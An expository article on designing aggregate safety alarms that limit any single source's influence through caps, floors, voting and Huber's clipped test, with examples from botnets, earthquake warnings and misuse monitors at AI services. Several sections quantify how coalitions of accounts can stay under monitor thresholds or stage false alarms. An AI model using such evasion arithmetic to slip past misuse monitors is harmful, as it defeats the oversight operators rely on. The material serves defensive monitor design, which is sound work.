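# Limiting any single source's influence on aggregate safety alarms

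## Aggregate alarms and the ways they fail

An aggregate alarm is a rule that combines evidence from many sources and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A source is anything the alarm counts separately, such as an account at an online service, a seismometer, a computer on a company network, or a client that helps train a shared model. Engineers build these alarms when no single source can show the danger, either because one reading is too unreliable to act on or because the danger comes from many small things added together.

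The mechanism has four steps. Each source produces a score, which may be a count, a measurement or a probability. The alarm combines the scores, most simply by adding them up. It compares the total with a threshold. If the total is higher, someone or something acts: an analyst starts an investigation, a train brakes, a program suspends an account. With $x_i$ for the score of source $i$ and $T$ for the threshold, the simplest aggregate alarm fires when

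$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n > T.$$

Huang, Garofalakis and colleagues describe this arrangement for computer networks in *Communication-Efficient Tracking of Distributed Cumulative Triggers*. Monitors on many machines send their measurements to a coordinator, which adds them up and raises an alarm when the sum is too high. Their example is a botnet, a set of hijacked computers that open connections to one victim. A careful attacker keeps every machine well below its maximum rate, so no single machine looks unusual and only the sum reveals the attack. (A sudden crowd of honest visitors would raise the same sum, as Huang and colleagues concede in a footnote.) AI companies have alarms of this kind too. For business customers whose software calls its Claude models directly, Anthropic warns the customer when violations across the entire account pass certain thresholds.

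### Ten thousand accounts

The running example is an imaginary AI service with 10,000 accounts. A classifier, a program that flags suspicious requests, checks everything the accounts send. Ordinary accounts trigger an average of 0.1 false flags a day each, or about 1,000 in total. If these flags arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their daily number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. The operator sets the alarm threshold five standard deviations above the mean, at 1,158 flags a day. The margin, which is the distance between the normal total and the threshold, is therefore 158 flags.

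Under the Poisson assumption, chance alone would carry the total over the five-standard-deviation threshold once in several thousand years. Real counts vary more than that assumption allows. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson modelled failed logins at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where legitimate users failed about 7 times in every 100 logins, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If the failures had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 2.55. People differ in how often they mistype, and one person's failures come in runs. If the flags in the running example were more variable in the same proportion, the margin of 158 would be only three standard deviations, and chance would trip the alarm about once every two years. The example keeps the Poisson assumption because it simplifies the arithmetic, but a real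 operator would have to measure the spread before trusting any such margin.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

An alarm can fail by firing when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent when something is (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

Huang and colleagues use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of all alarms that are false. Most writers on detection use it to mean the share of innocent cases that set off an alarm, and it has that meaning from here on. The two numbers can differ greatly because of the base rate, the share of cases in which something really is wrong.

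Suppose a service handles a million coding sessions, of which 100 are misuse, and its monitor catches 90 of those. Both figures are illustrative. For the false alarm rate there is a measured value: in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a monitor that reads a model's internal activations flagged 0.56% of benign coding sessions. Applied to the 999,900 innocent sessions, that rate gives about 5,600 false alarms. The operator faces some 5,690 alarms, of which 90 are real, or 1.6%. In general, with $\pi$ for the base rate, $d$ for the share of misuse that the monitor detects and $f$ for the false alarm rate,

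$$P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Halving the false alarm rate would nearly double the 1.6%, whereas perfect detection would raise it only to 1.8%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. His hypothetical installation writes a million log records a day, of which about 20 belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of its alarms are real. Axelsson doubted that such rates were attainable, but some current systems come much closer. The classifier system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has a first check that uses little compute and a second that uses more. The first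 passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second, and the system as a whole refused 0.05%. If we use that refusal rate in the earlier session calculation, treating queries as sessions and every refusal as a mistake, about 15% of the alarms are real. This is a large improvement, though there are still five or six false alarms for every true one.

Published test results tend to hide the problem, because test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. They then recalculated the performance of a respectable detector of their own, assuming attacks in 2% of sessions, and found that it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards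 a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, sensibly measure how much misuse a monitor can catch within a fixed budget for reviewing false positives. But their budget allows flags on up to 10% of benign traces, which is fine for comparing monitors but could mean 100,000 false alarms at a million sessions.

Small errors in the threshold matter for the same reason. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) describes about 2,500 detectors that produced some two million anomaly scores in five hours. A slightly mistuned threshold could yield tens of thousands of alerts an hour, so the paper proposes fixing the alert rate in advance. If an event counts as anomalous only when the probability of an event at least as unusual is at most $\beta$, then $N$ events produce at most $\beta N$ alerts on average. With two million scores and $\beta$ at 1 in 100,000,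 that is at most 20 alerts on average. The guarantee holds only while the data come from the distribution that the detector assumes.

An aggregate alarm eases the base-rate problem because it has far fewer chances to be wrong by luck. It requires one decision a day about all 10,000 accounts, while per-source alarms, which each fire when one source alone exceeds a set level, require 10,000. The remaining errors occur when a source stops behaving like the others, through a fault or on purpose.

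### One bad source

Suppose a bug in one customer's script makes it send the same harmless request to the imaginary service over and over, and the classifier happens to flag that request. The script produces 500 flags in a day. This raises the total to about 1,500, far above the threshold of 1,158, although the other 9,999 accounts have behaved as usual.

Single sources dominate real totals too. Javed and Paxson built an aggregate alarm on failed logins across the whole laboratory. Each time it fired, they removed the remote machine with the most failures and checked whether the alarm would still have fired. About three quarters of the time it would not have, even though they had already removed the noisiest password guessers. Many of these single sources were presumably real attackers working alone, so the alarms were not all false, but they depended on one machine. Javed and Paxson also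 looked by hand at the legitimate users with the longest runs of failures, and every case appeared to be automation that someone had set up with the wrong password.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) documented a far more public case, its earthquake early warning system. The system fits the four steps: seismometers report shaking, the system combines their reports to estimate the earthquake's location and size, it compares the predicted shaking with a threshold, and trains stop. According to *Developments of the Nationwide Earthquake Early Warning System in Japan* (Kodera, Hayashimoto and colleagues, 2021), the system started with roughly a thousand stations.

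At 16:56 on 8 August 2013, three stations in and around Wakayama prefecture detected a nearby magnitude 2.3 earthquake, too weak to feel. At almost the same moment, a seabed seismometer sent a burst of noise. The warning system treated the noise as strong shaking from the same earthquake, estimated a magnitude of 7.8 and issued a public warning that forecast shaking up to 7, the top of the Japanese scale. Railways from the Tokyo region to Kyushu stopped or delayed trains, affecting more than 400,000 passengers, according to JMA's review, *平成25年8月8日の過大予測事例への対応について* (2014).

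The review traces the noise to two small faults in a relay station on land. A broken receiver stamped the seismometer's data with wrong times. The software should have discarded that stretch of data but filled it with zeros instead. An accelerometer on the seabed has a constant offset, so it does not read zero at rest, and the jump to zero looked like a sudden, violent acceleration.

On 1 August 2016, noise at one station near Tokyo Bay again produced a forecast of maximum shaking. The forecast went out on the system's forecast service, and the agency cancelled it 15 seconds later when neighbouring stations recorded nothing. No public warning was issued, because that requires shaking at two or more stations, according to JMA's notice *平成28年8月1日17時09分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016). This rule could not have helped in 2013, when three stations had detected a real tremor and the faulty one then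 determined the estimate of its size. Requiring several sources prevents one source from starting an alarm alone, but it doesn't limit how much that source can add once others have joined in.

JMA stopped using all five of its seabed seismometers for warnings until the software was fixed, accepting that warnings of earthquakes near them might come 2 to 12 seconds late (*８月８日16時56分頃の緊急地震速報の過大な震度予想の原因と対処について*, 2013). For people close to an earthquake, that delay can be most of the warning time. The agency later adopted a narrower rule, described by Kodera and colleagues, under which the system estimates a magnitude from seabed instruments only when at least three of them have reported.

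A safeguard against a single bad source can also fail on particular inputs. The Airbus A330 carries three units that measure the angle of the airflow, and its flight computers compared all three. When one of the two main readings deviated, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. On a Qantas flight in October 2008, one unit produced false spikes that happened to come 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers pitched the aircraft down, injuring at least 119 people. The Australian investigators' report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), found no other such case in over 28 million flight hours. The pattern that defeated the rule was very rare by chance, but an adversary who knew the rule could produce it deliberately.

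### Coalitions

Unlike a faulty sensor, an adversary can also act through many sources at once. A coalition, meaning a set of sources controlled by or working for one adversary, can threaten an aggregate alarm in two opposite ways.

A coalition can try to hide by dividing its activity over many sources so that each one looks ordinary. In the running example, a per-source alarm set at four flags a day would give a false alarm about once a month. Two hundred accounts that each add one flag a day would hardly ever trip it, but they would trip the aggregate alarm on most days, because they raise the total to about 1,200. A coalition of only 50 such accounts raises the average total to 1,050, which is within the margin. The aggregate alarm then stays silent for years at a time, while the coalition produces more than 18,000 flags a year.

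Password guessers routinely spread their attempts across machines on this scale. Javed and Paxson report a campaign against two decoy servers in Norway in the summer of 2010, in which 5,568 machines made 23,009 login attempts over 56 days, about four per machine. They also found coordinated attacks at the Berkeley laboratory that lasted up to a month and a half. A detector that checked each machine separately would have missed all of these attacks.

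The other threat is a coalition that sets the alarm off on purpose. In the example, 158 accounts with one extra flag each bring the average total up to the threshold, and the alarm then fires about every other day. One gain for the adversary is that reviewers grow tired of false alarms. Axelsson notes that the conventional wisdom among burglars has long been to defeat electronic alarms in the daytime, when false alarms have made the guards lax, and he expects a security officer whose alarms are mostly false to learn to ignore them all. Reviewers busy with a staged alarm also have less time for a real one.

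The adversary may instead want to provoke the response itself, if it would harm innocent people. A false alarm in April 2026 shows the damage such a response can do, although nobody has linked it to an attacker. Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, with a notice that cited "a high volume of signals associated with your account", as NDTV reported. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, records that employees lost access to key workflows and data. Anthropic later restored access. Anyone able to produce such signals in a competitor's name could get the competitor's accounts suspended, so an operator has to ask who could profit from provoking each automatic response.

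The usual remedy for the broken script is a cap, also called clipping, which limits what one source can add to the total by counting any larger contribution as the limit. A cap can reduce the script's 500 flags to a handful, but it has no effect on 158 accounts that add one flag each.

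## What a cap does to an alarm, in numbers

An alarm with a cap of $c$ compares this total with its threshold:

$$S_c = \min(x_1, c) + \min(x_2, c) + \dots + \min(x_n, c).$$

With a cap of 3 in the running example, the broken script's 500 flags count as 3, and the day's total is about 1,003 instead of 1,500.

Wagner (2004), in *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks*, points out that secure channels and careful programming cannot replace a limit on each source's influence, because the weakness is in the aggregation function itself. A single input can move a sum or an average by any amount.

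### The guarantee

The bounds take only a few lines of arithmetic. Scores are never negative, so a capped score lies between 0 and $c$, and one source can change the total by at most $c$ whatever it reports. It follows that $m$ sources can change the total by at most $mc$. If the normal total is a margin $M$ below the threshold, those $m$ sources can trip the alarm only if

$$mc > M, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m > \frac{M}{c}.$$

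If the margin is 158 and each account is capped at 3, then 52 accounts can add at most 156, so it takes at least 53 to trip the alarm. Wagner derives the matching bound for an average of $n$ readings, each forced into a range from $l$ to $u$: $k$ captured sensors can shift it by at most $k(u-l)/n$. Both bounds hold even if the adversary sees everyone else's readings before choosing what to send.

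The cap costs almost nothing on ordinary days. Under the Poisson assumption an honest account has about 4 chances in a million of producing more than three flags in a day, so across all 10,000 accounts the cap removes about one flag every 25 days. Real accounts are less regular and would lose more. (*Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, a 2025 paper on privacy-preserving averages, treats the same loss as the bias of a clipped estimate.)

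### The hidden amount

A cap hides the extent of hostile activity above it from the aggregate alarm. If the cap is 3 flags, an account with 9 or 9,000 flags adds the same amount to the total as an account with 3. A cap therefore needs a per-source alarm too. Suppose the per-source alarm fires when an account reaches 10 flags in a day. Fifty-two accounts could each produce 9 flags a day without tripping it, and the aggregate alarm would count only 156 of their 468 flags, just inside the margin.

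With a cap of 9 instead, only 17 accounts fit within the margin. They produce 153 flags, and the alarm counts every one. The lower cap triples the number of faulty accounts that the alarm can tolerate, and it also triples what a coalition can hide. In general, if the per-source alarm fires at $a$ flags and the cap is below $a$, the hidden amount is about

$$H \approx \frac{M}{c}\,(a-1),$$

or roughly the number of noisy sources that the alarm tolerates, times the level at which the per-source alarm catches one.

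This limit applies to any formula that uses only the scores. If the alarm is designed to stay silent whatever any 52 accounts do, provided each stays under 10 flags, it will also stay silent when one adversary controls all 52, because the scores are the same. To reduce how much an adversary can hide, the operator has to tolerate fewer noisy accounts, catch single accounts earlier (at 5 flags a day instead of 10, the 468 falls to 208), or use evidence other than the scores.

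The honest accounts' daily total varies with a standard deviation of about 31.6, which the arithmetic so far has ignored. With that variation, a coalition that lifts the average to 1,156, just under the threshold, trips the alarm on about 47% of days and can expect to last about two days. To keep the daily risk to 1%, it would have to shrink to 28 accounts and 252 flags a day. For a 90% chance of lasting a year, it would have to shrink to 16 accounts and 144 flags a day, which is still more than 50,000 flags over the year. With a cap of 9, the same chance would limit it to 5 accounts and 45 flags a day.

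The per-source alarm carries a similar risk, because an adversary rarely knows exactly which requests the classifier will flag. If an account's daily flags follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 9, it reaches 10 on about four days in ten. It has to average 3 a day to reach 10 only about once in two and a half years. At that rate the cap hides little, since the account still adds an average of about 2.3 flags a day to the capped total. The figure of 468 is a worst case that assumes the adversary has precise control over its flags.

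### Caps and floors

An adversary who meets a cap can defeat a per-source alarm by dividing the work among more accounts, but this never lowers a capped total and often raises it. Caps on a total therefore don't reward spreading the work thinly, contrary to what people often say.

The rule that rewards thin spreading is a floor, which ignores small scores. Take two accounts with six flags between them, and compare a cap that counts each account's first three flags with a floor that counts only the flags after the third:

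| Split of six flags | Total with a cap of 3 | Total above a floor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 and 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 and 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 |

The two totals in each row add up to six, so if a more even split raises the capped total, it lowers the floored total by the same amount.

The same holds for any number of accounts. Suppose one flag moves from a busier account to a quieter one, without making the quieter account the busier of the two. If the busier account was above the cap, its capped count doesn't change, and the quieter account's count rises by one if it was below the cap. If the busier account was at or below the cap, the quieter one was below the cap, so the gain offsets the loss and the total doesn't change. A series of such moves can produce any more even division of the same activity, so spreading activity more evenly never reduces the capped total.

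Cruder floors discard an account's whole score when it is below a set level, or count only the accounts that reach that level. The total can rise for a while as activity spreads, because more accounts reach the level, but it drops to zero once every account is below it. If the level is three flags, a thousand accounts with two flags each add nothing to the total.

So a cap makes small coalitions harder to detect when their members exceed it, and a floor does the same for coalitions that spread their flags thinly across accounts. The earlier coalition of 50 accounts with one flag each escapes the capped alarm, but it escapes an alarm based on an uncapped sum just as easily.

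Account lockout sets a floor, because the system ignores the first few wrong passwords on each account. Attackers respond by trying one common password on many accounts. MITRE's *Brute Force* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, records a campaign that made only one sign-in attempt in 24 hours. For detection, it recommends looking for many failures with the same or similar passwords across different accounts, which is a pooled count with no per-account floor.

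### Logarithms and votes

Instead of using a hard cap, an alarm can limit each source's influence by adding up logarithms of the scores, giving each source one vote, or firing when at least $k$ sources reach some level. The table shows how each rule counts nine flags when they come from one, three or nine accounts. The last column gives roughly how many flags a day a coalition can produce while the average total stays within the margin, with the per-source alarm still at 10. Each rule has its own threshold, set so that chance alone would trip the alarm about once in several thousand years.

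| Rule | 9 flags, 1 account | 9 flags, 3 accounts | 9 flags, 9 accounts | Hidden flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 9 | 9 | 9 | 160 |
| Hard cap of 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 470 |
| Logarithm, $\ln(1+x)$ | 2.3 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 400 |
| One vote per account with any flag | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1,300 |
| At least 11 accounts with 3 or more flags | 1 | 3 | 0 | no limit |

The logarithm has no ceiling, but it grows so slowly that one account would need 511 flags to add as much as nine accounts with one flag each. One vote per account is the strictest limit on a noisy source, but it hides far more than the cap of 3 does. The last rule also limits every account to one vote, so fewer than 11 accounts can rarely trigger it. Because it has a floor, any number of accounts can each produce two flags a day without being detected.

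AbuseIPDB is a public service where system administrators report internet addresses that attack them. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it rates each address from 0 to 100, starting from the natural logarithm of distinct user reports. Older reports count for less, and some users' reports weigh slightly more. The stated aim is to prevent any single reporter from dominating a rating, and most of that protection presumably comes from counting distinct users. Taking the logarithm of a finished total cannot change which totals are above a threshold, because a larger count always has a larger logarithm. It mainly changes the scale, so that going from 10 reporters to 100 raises the rating as much as going from 1 to 10.

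*Clio*, the 2024 paper on Anthropic's system for summarising how people use Claude, describes an "at least $k$ sources" rule meant to protect privacy. The system groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. This helps keep one person's conversations away from analysts, but it would also hide a small coalition with an unusual purpose.

Industrial safety engineers have long studied $k$-out-of-$n$ voting, usually with two to four sensors that can shut down a plant. Lundteigen and Rausand describe the basic tradeoff in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. A group that needs $k$ votes out of $n$ still works when up to $n-k$ sensors fail to respond, and it stays quiet when up to $k-1$ sensors signal falsely. One-out-of-three voting tolerates two dead sensors and no false signals, whereas two-out-of-three tolerates one of each. With $n$ fixed, each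 extra vote required lets the group tolerate one more false signal but one fewer dead sensor.

Those figures assume that sensors fail separately. If each sensor gives false signals at a rate $\lambda$, a fraction $\beta$ of these has a cause that strikes all the sensors at once, and a repair takes a time $\tau$, the false alarm rate of a two-out-of-three group is approximately

$$6\,[(1-\beta)\lambda]^2\,\tau + \beta\lambda.$$

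Suppose each sensor signals falsely once in ten years, repairs take eight hours and 5% of the false signals have a shared cause. An alarm that needs only one of three sensors to signal would go off falsely about every three years. If it needed two, separate failures alone would cause a false alarm about every 20,000 years, but shared causes shorten the interval to about 200 years. Separate failures contribute so little that Lundteigen and Rausand leave them out of their summary formula.

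When several sources share a cable, a software version or an owner, $M/c$ overstates how many separate things have to go wrong. ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), uses several detection algorithms. One requires signals from at least four stations and from 40% of the stations nearby. Another requires at least four neighbouring stations to exceed a set acceleration. On 4 December 2025 the system nevertheless warned the public of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. Five stations had sent false readings. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes three of these to one communications fault, a fourth to a broken seismometer and a fifth to local noise in a city. The five stations met the minimum of four but provided only three independent pieces of evidence.

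### Votes from hostile sources

Engineers call a source Byzantine if it may report anything at all, including values chosen to do the most damage. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, worked out how many such sources a vote can survive. In their model every sensor observes the same possible event and sends one bit. A sensor correctly detects the event with probability $P_d$ and sees it falsely with probability $P_f$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the sensors is Byzantine, and in the most damaging case these always send the opposite of what they see. The gap between the chance of a "yes" vote when the event is real and when it is not then shrinks to

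$$(1-2\alpha)(P_d - P_f).$$

When half the sensors are Byzantine, the gap is zero, so a "yes" is equally likely either way and no rule for combining the votes can do better than ignoring them all. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) states that with very many sensors, decisions can stay reliable unless more than half are Byzantine.

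With few sensors, a much smaller share of Byzantine sensors is enough to do damage. Suppose 11 sensors, each right 90% of the time, decide by majority. The majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If each sensor has a one in five chance of being Byzantine and reporting the opposite of its reading, the majority is wrong about 4% of the time, more than a hundred times as often.

The limit of one half does not carry over to a misuse alarm, where the bad sources are themselves the event the alarm is supposed to find. Accurate seismometers all record the same earthquake, so together they can outweigh the ones that give false readings. But honest accounts at an AI service provide no information about what a coalition of 52 accounts is doing, so their low scores are no evidence that the coalition is harmless.

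For the same reason, the statistics that best resist bad sources can be useless here. Wagner recommends the median for many sensor networks because its breakdown point is one half, meaning that at least half the sources must be bad to make it arbitrarily wrong. In the running example, about 90% of accounts have no flags on a given day, so the median is zero and would stay zero until more than 4,000 accounts joined the misuse. Wagner warns against robust averaging when only a few sensors may pick up the event. His example is a fire alarm that may have to sound when one sensor detects smoke, and he accepts that anyone able to fool one sensor can then set it off.

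### The price of a deliberate false alarm

The cap also determines how many accounts it takes to trip the alarm on purpose. Without a cap, one account with 159 flags raises the average total above the threshold. With a cap of 3, it takes 53 accounts with 3 flags each, and none of them comes near the per-source alarm. The aggregate alarm then fires on about half of all days. To be 99% certain that it fires on a particular day, an adversary needs 78 accounts under the same cap. With a cap of 9, 18 accounts are enough for about a 50% chance.

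The number of flags needed to stage an alarm hardly changes with the cap, because the flags must always exceed the margin, but a lower cap means they must come from more accounts. If each account costs an adversary $p$, a staged alarm costs about $pM/c$. Halving the cap doubles both this cost and the amount of misuse that can stay hidden, since both are proportional to $M/c$. An operator who worries mostly about staged alarms will therefore prefer a lower cap than one who worries mostly about hidden misuse.

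This obstacle exists only if the adversary has to control the sources. Account lockout is again the exception, because the system counts failures against the account under attack, and anyone can type a wrong password for somebody else's account. MITRE warns that too strict a lockout policy can make a system unusable by locking every targeted account. Under such a policy, a stranger can lock out a whole company with a few wrong passwords per employee, and no limit on what each account adds to a total would prevent it.

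## Clipping as the best test when some data are bad

We have not yet justified the cap of 3 in the running example, or the choice of a cap over a more sophisticated rule. Robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are wrong, addresses both questions. If we assume that a certain share of the data is bad, the test that does best when the bad data are as harmful as possible is a clipped one.

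### The contamination model

Let $P$ be the distribution of scores from honest sources. In the contamination model, the alarm instead receives scores from the mixture

$$(1-e)P + eH,$$

where $e$ is the share of bad data and $H$ may be any distribution at all, including one that an adversary has designed. Ordinary carelessness already makes $e$ fairly large. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, cites a spot check of a clinic's medical data that found 8 to 12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings with 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected. He concludes that 5 to 10% wrong values are the rule in a data set.

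The influence function measures how strongly a statistic reacts to a very small amount of bad data at one value. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially a first derivative. If $T(P)$ is the value of the statistic when the scores follow $P$, and $\delta_x$ is the distribution that always gives the value $x$, then

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)P + t\,\delta_x\big) - T(P)}{t}.$$

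Adding a source that reports $x$ to $n$ others moves the statistic by roughly $\mathrm{IF}(x)/n$. For the mean, $\mathrm{IF}(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the mean, so it grows without limit as $x$ becomes more extreme, whereas for the median it stays the same.

Two other statistics fall between the mean and the median. The 10% trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest tenths of the scores and averages the rest. The Huber estimator moves every score more than $k$ from the estimate to exactly $k$ away, then averages the scores; the estimate is the value for which this average equals the estimate itself. The table compares all four statistics on normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. The worst error is calculated assuming very many sources.

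| Statistic | Largest influence of one score | Breakdown point | Worst error with 5% bad data | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | 0 | unlimited | 100% |
| Median | 1.25 | 50% | 0.066 | 64% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.60 | 10% | 0.089 | 94% |
| Huber estimator, $k = 1.5$ | 1.73 | 50% | 0.091 | 96% |

An efficiency of 64% means that the median of 100 clean scores is only about as precise as the mean of 64. The Huber estimator wastes less than 4% of the data, and its worst error is just 0.025 standard deviations larger than the median's, so clipping protects against bad data here with little loss of precision. The mean is perfectly efficient on clean data, but Hampel reports a calculation by the statistician John Tukey in which its efficiency drops to about 70%, and the median does better, when a tenth of the data has three times the usual spread.

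### Huber's clipped test

Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that a source gives score $x$ when nothing is wrong, and $p_1(x)$ the probability when something is. The ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ measures how strongly that score favours raising the alarm. When the data are clean and independent, the best test multiplies the ratios from all the sources and raises the alarm if the product is high enough. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false alarm rate misses real problems less often.

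Suppose the imaginary AI service is testing whether the average has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 flags per account. An account with $x$ flags has a ratio of $2^x \exp(-0.1)$. On a normal day with 1,000 flags, the logarithms of the 10,000 ratios add up to about −307, which is overwhelming evidence that nothing has changed. The one account with the broken script and its 500 flags adds 347, bringing the sum to about +40, which is overwhelming evidence of a doubling.

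Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, observed that a single ratio near zero or infinity can upset the whole product. He replaced the product with

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \max\!\left(c',\ \min\!\left(c'',\ \frac{p_1(x_j)}{p_0(x_j)}\right)\right).$$

In logarithms this is a capped sum, with the upper limit $c''$ acting as the cap. The lower limit $c'$ prevents any one source from silencing the alarm by reporting a value that is almost impossible under the alarm hypothesis.

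The share of bad data fixes both limits. If $A$ is the set of scores whose ratio is above $c''$, and $B$ the set whose ratio is below $c'$, then

$$\frac{P_1(A)}{c''} - P_0(A) = \frac{e}{1-e} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c'\,P_0(B) - P_1(B) = \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

For the running example with 50 bad accounts, or $e = 0.5\%$, the first equation gives $c'' \approx 1.81$. That is the ratio of an account with exactly one flag, so Huber's test counts each account's first flag and ignores the rest. A cap of 2 would be right for about 1.6 bad accounts in 10,000, and a cap of 3 only if $e$ were about 4 in a million. The limit is strict because only about 47 honest accounts have two or more flags on a normal day. Fifty hostile accounts could double that number, which makes high counts poor evidence about everyone else.

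Whether an operator should use such a strict cap depends on the alarm's purpose. Huber's test is designed to detect a change in the honest majority, and it treats a coalition of 50 accounts as bad data. One vote per account is less suitable for an operator who wants to detect the coalition, because it hides nearly three times as many flags as the cap of 3.

### Why no other rule does better

The proof starts with the adversary's best strategy. To cause false alarms, the adversary should add its bad data at scores with a high ratio, because those look most like the real event. This makes these scores more common on a normal day, which lowers their ratio. The adversary can continue until every ratio above $c''$ has fallen to $c''$, at which point its share $e$ is used up (the first equation). To cause misses, it adds data at scores with low ratios until those ratios have all risen to $c'$.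 The resulting distributions, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$, are the least favourable pair, and the ratio of $Q_1$ to $Q_0$ is exactly Huber's clipped ratio.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test separates $Q_0$ from $Q_1$ better than the one based on the product of their likelihood ratios, which is Huber's test. Every other test therefore does at least as badly against this adversary. No other adversary can do more harm to Huber's test, because under $Q_0$ all the bad data already sit at the upper limit, and different bad data could only lower the clipped ratios or leave them unchanged. Under $Q_1$ the bad data sit at the lower limit, and different bad data could only raise the ratios or leave them unchanged. Clipping therefore has the best worst-case performance of any test, provided the two hypotheses and $e$ are right.

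In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) extended the result to an adversary who can only delete data, and the best test is again a clipped one. They also considered an adversary who sees all the honest data before choosing the bad data. Seeing the data first helps the adversary little more than a slightly larger $e$ would.

The test's weakness is that the operator has to assume a value for $e$, the share of bad data. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's $\epsilon$-Contamination Model* (2015) notes that nobody can estimate this share from the data when the bad data may be anything. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed cases in which a slight underestimate makes the test no better than guessing, with its false alarm rate and miss rate adding up to 1 as the data grow. A slight overestimate can greatly increase the amount of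 data needed. Their cases are artificial, with only three possible scores, but they suggest that an operator should err toward overestimating $e$ and accept the need for more data.

(The contamination model also applies to alarms that run continuously, for which Zhang, Mei and Shi (2019), in *Robust Change Detection for Large-Scale Data Streams*, define a breakdown point of their own, and clipping also works on the long vectors that training clients send.)

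### What no amount of data can reveal

Even the best test fails if the two hypotheses are too close together. Suppose the adversary adds bad data $H_0$ when nothing is wrong and $H_1$ when something is. It wins outright if

$$(1-e)P_0 + eH_0 = (1-e)P_1 + eH_1,$$

because the alarm then receives the same distribution in both cases. Rearranging gives

$$(1-e)(P_0 - P_1) = e(H_1 - H_0).$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is never more than 1, so the right-hand side amounts to at most $e$, and the equation can hold only if

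$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) \le \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

The adversary can also succeed whenever the distance is that small. It fills $H_0$ with the scores that are more common under $P_1$, and $H_1$ with those that are more common under $P_0$. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses this limit to build a general theory of estimation error.

For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means $\delta$ apart, the distance is $2\Phi(\delta/2) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $e = 5\%$, the limit on this distance is 0.0526, which corresponds to $\delta \approx 0.13$. Any smaller shift is undetectable. With 10,000 clean sources, a shift of 0.13 would be 13 standard errors. The threshold for a detectable shift is about 0.025 standard deviations with 1% bad data and about 0.28 with 10%. At 50%, the distance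 limit reaches its maximum of 1, so no two hypotheses can be told apart. Votes from Byzantine sensors also become worthless at this point.

The limit explains the median's worst error of 0.066 in the table. If nobody can distinguish two populations whose means are 0.132 apart, any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.066 for one of them. Extra sources therefore stop helping fairly soon. According to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024), the unavoidable error in this kind of problem is on the order of $1/\sqrt{n} + e$. With 5% bad data, $e$ is larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$ beyond 400 sources.

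In the running example with 50 hostile accounts, the same calculation puts the limit at a general rise from 1,000 flags a day to about 1,055. No test on a day's scores can distinguish a smaller rise from normal traffic in which 50 accounts imitate that rise, and collecting more scores of the same kind doesn't help.

### From one source to a group

An operator might want a stronger guarantee than a cap on the total: that no single source can greatly change the probability that the alarm fires. Differential privacy, a standard developed to protect individuals in published statistics, makes this guarantee precise. *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (Canonne, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the version for a yes-or-no test. Let $g$ be the probability that the alarm fires on a given set of reports. If one source changes its report, both $g$ and $1-g$ may change by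 a factor of at most $\exp(\varepsilon)$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee. An alarm can meet this guarantee only if it decides partly at random, for example by adding noise to the total.

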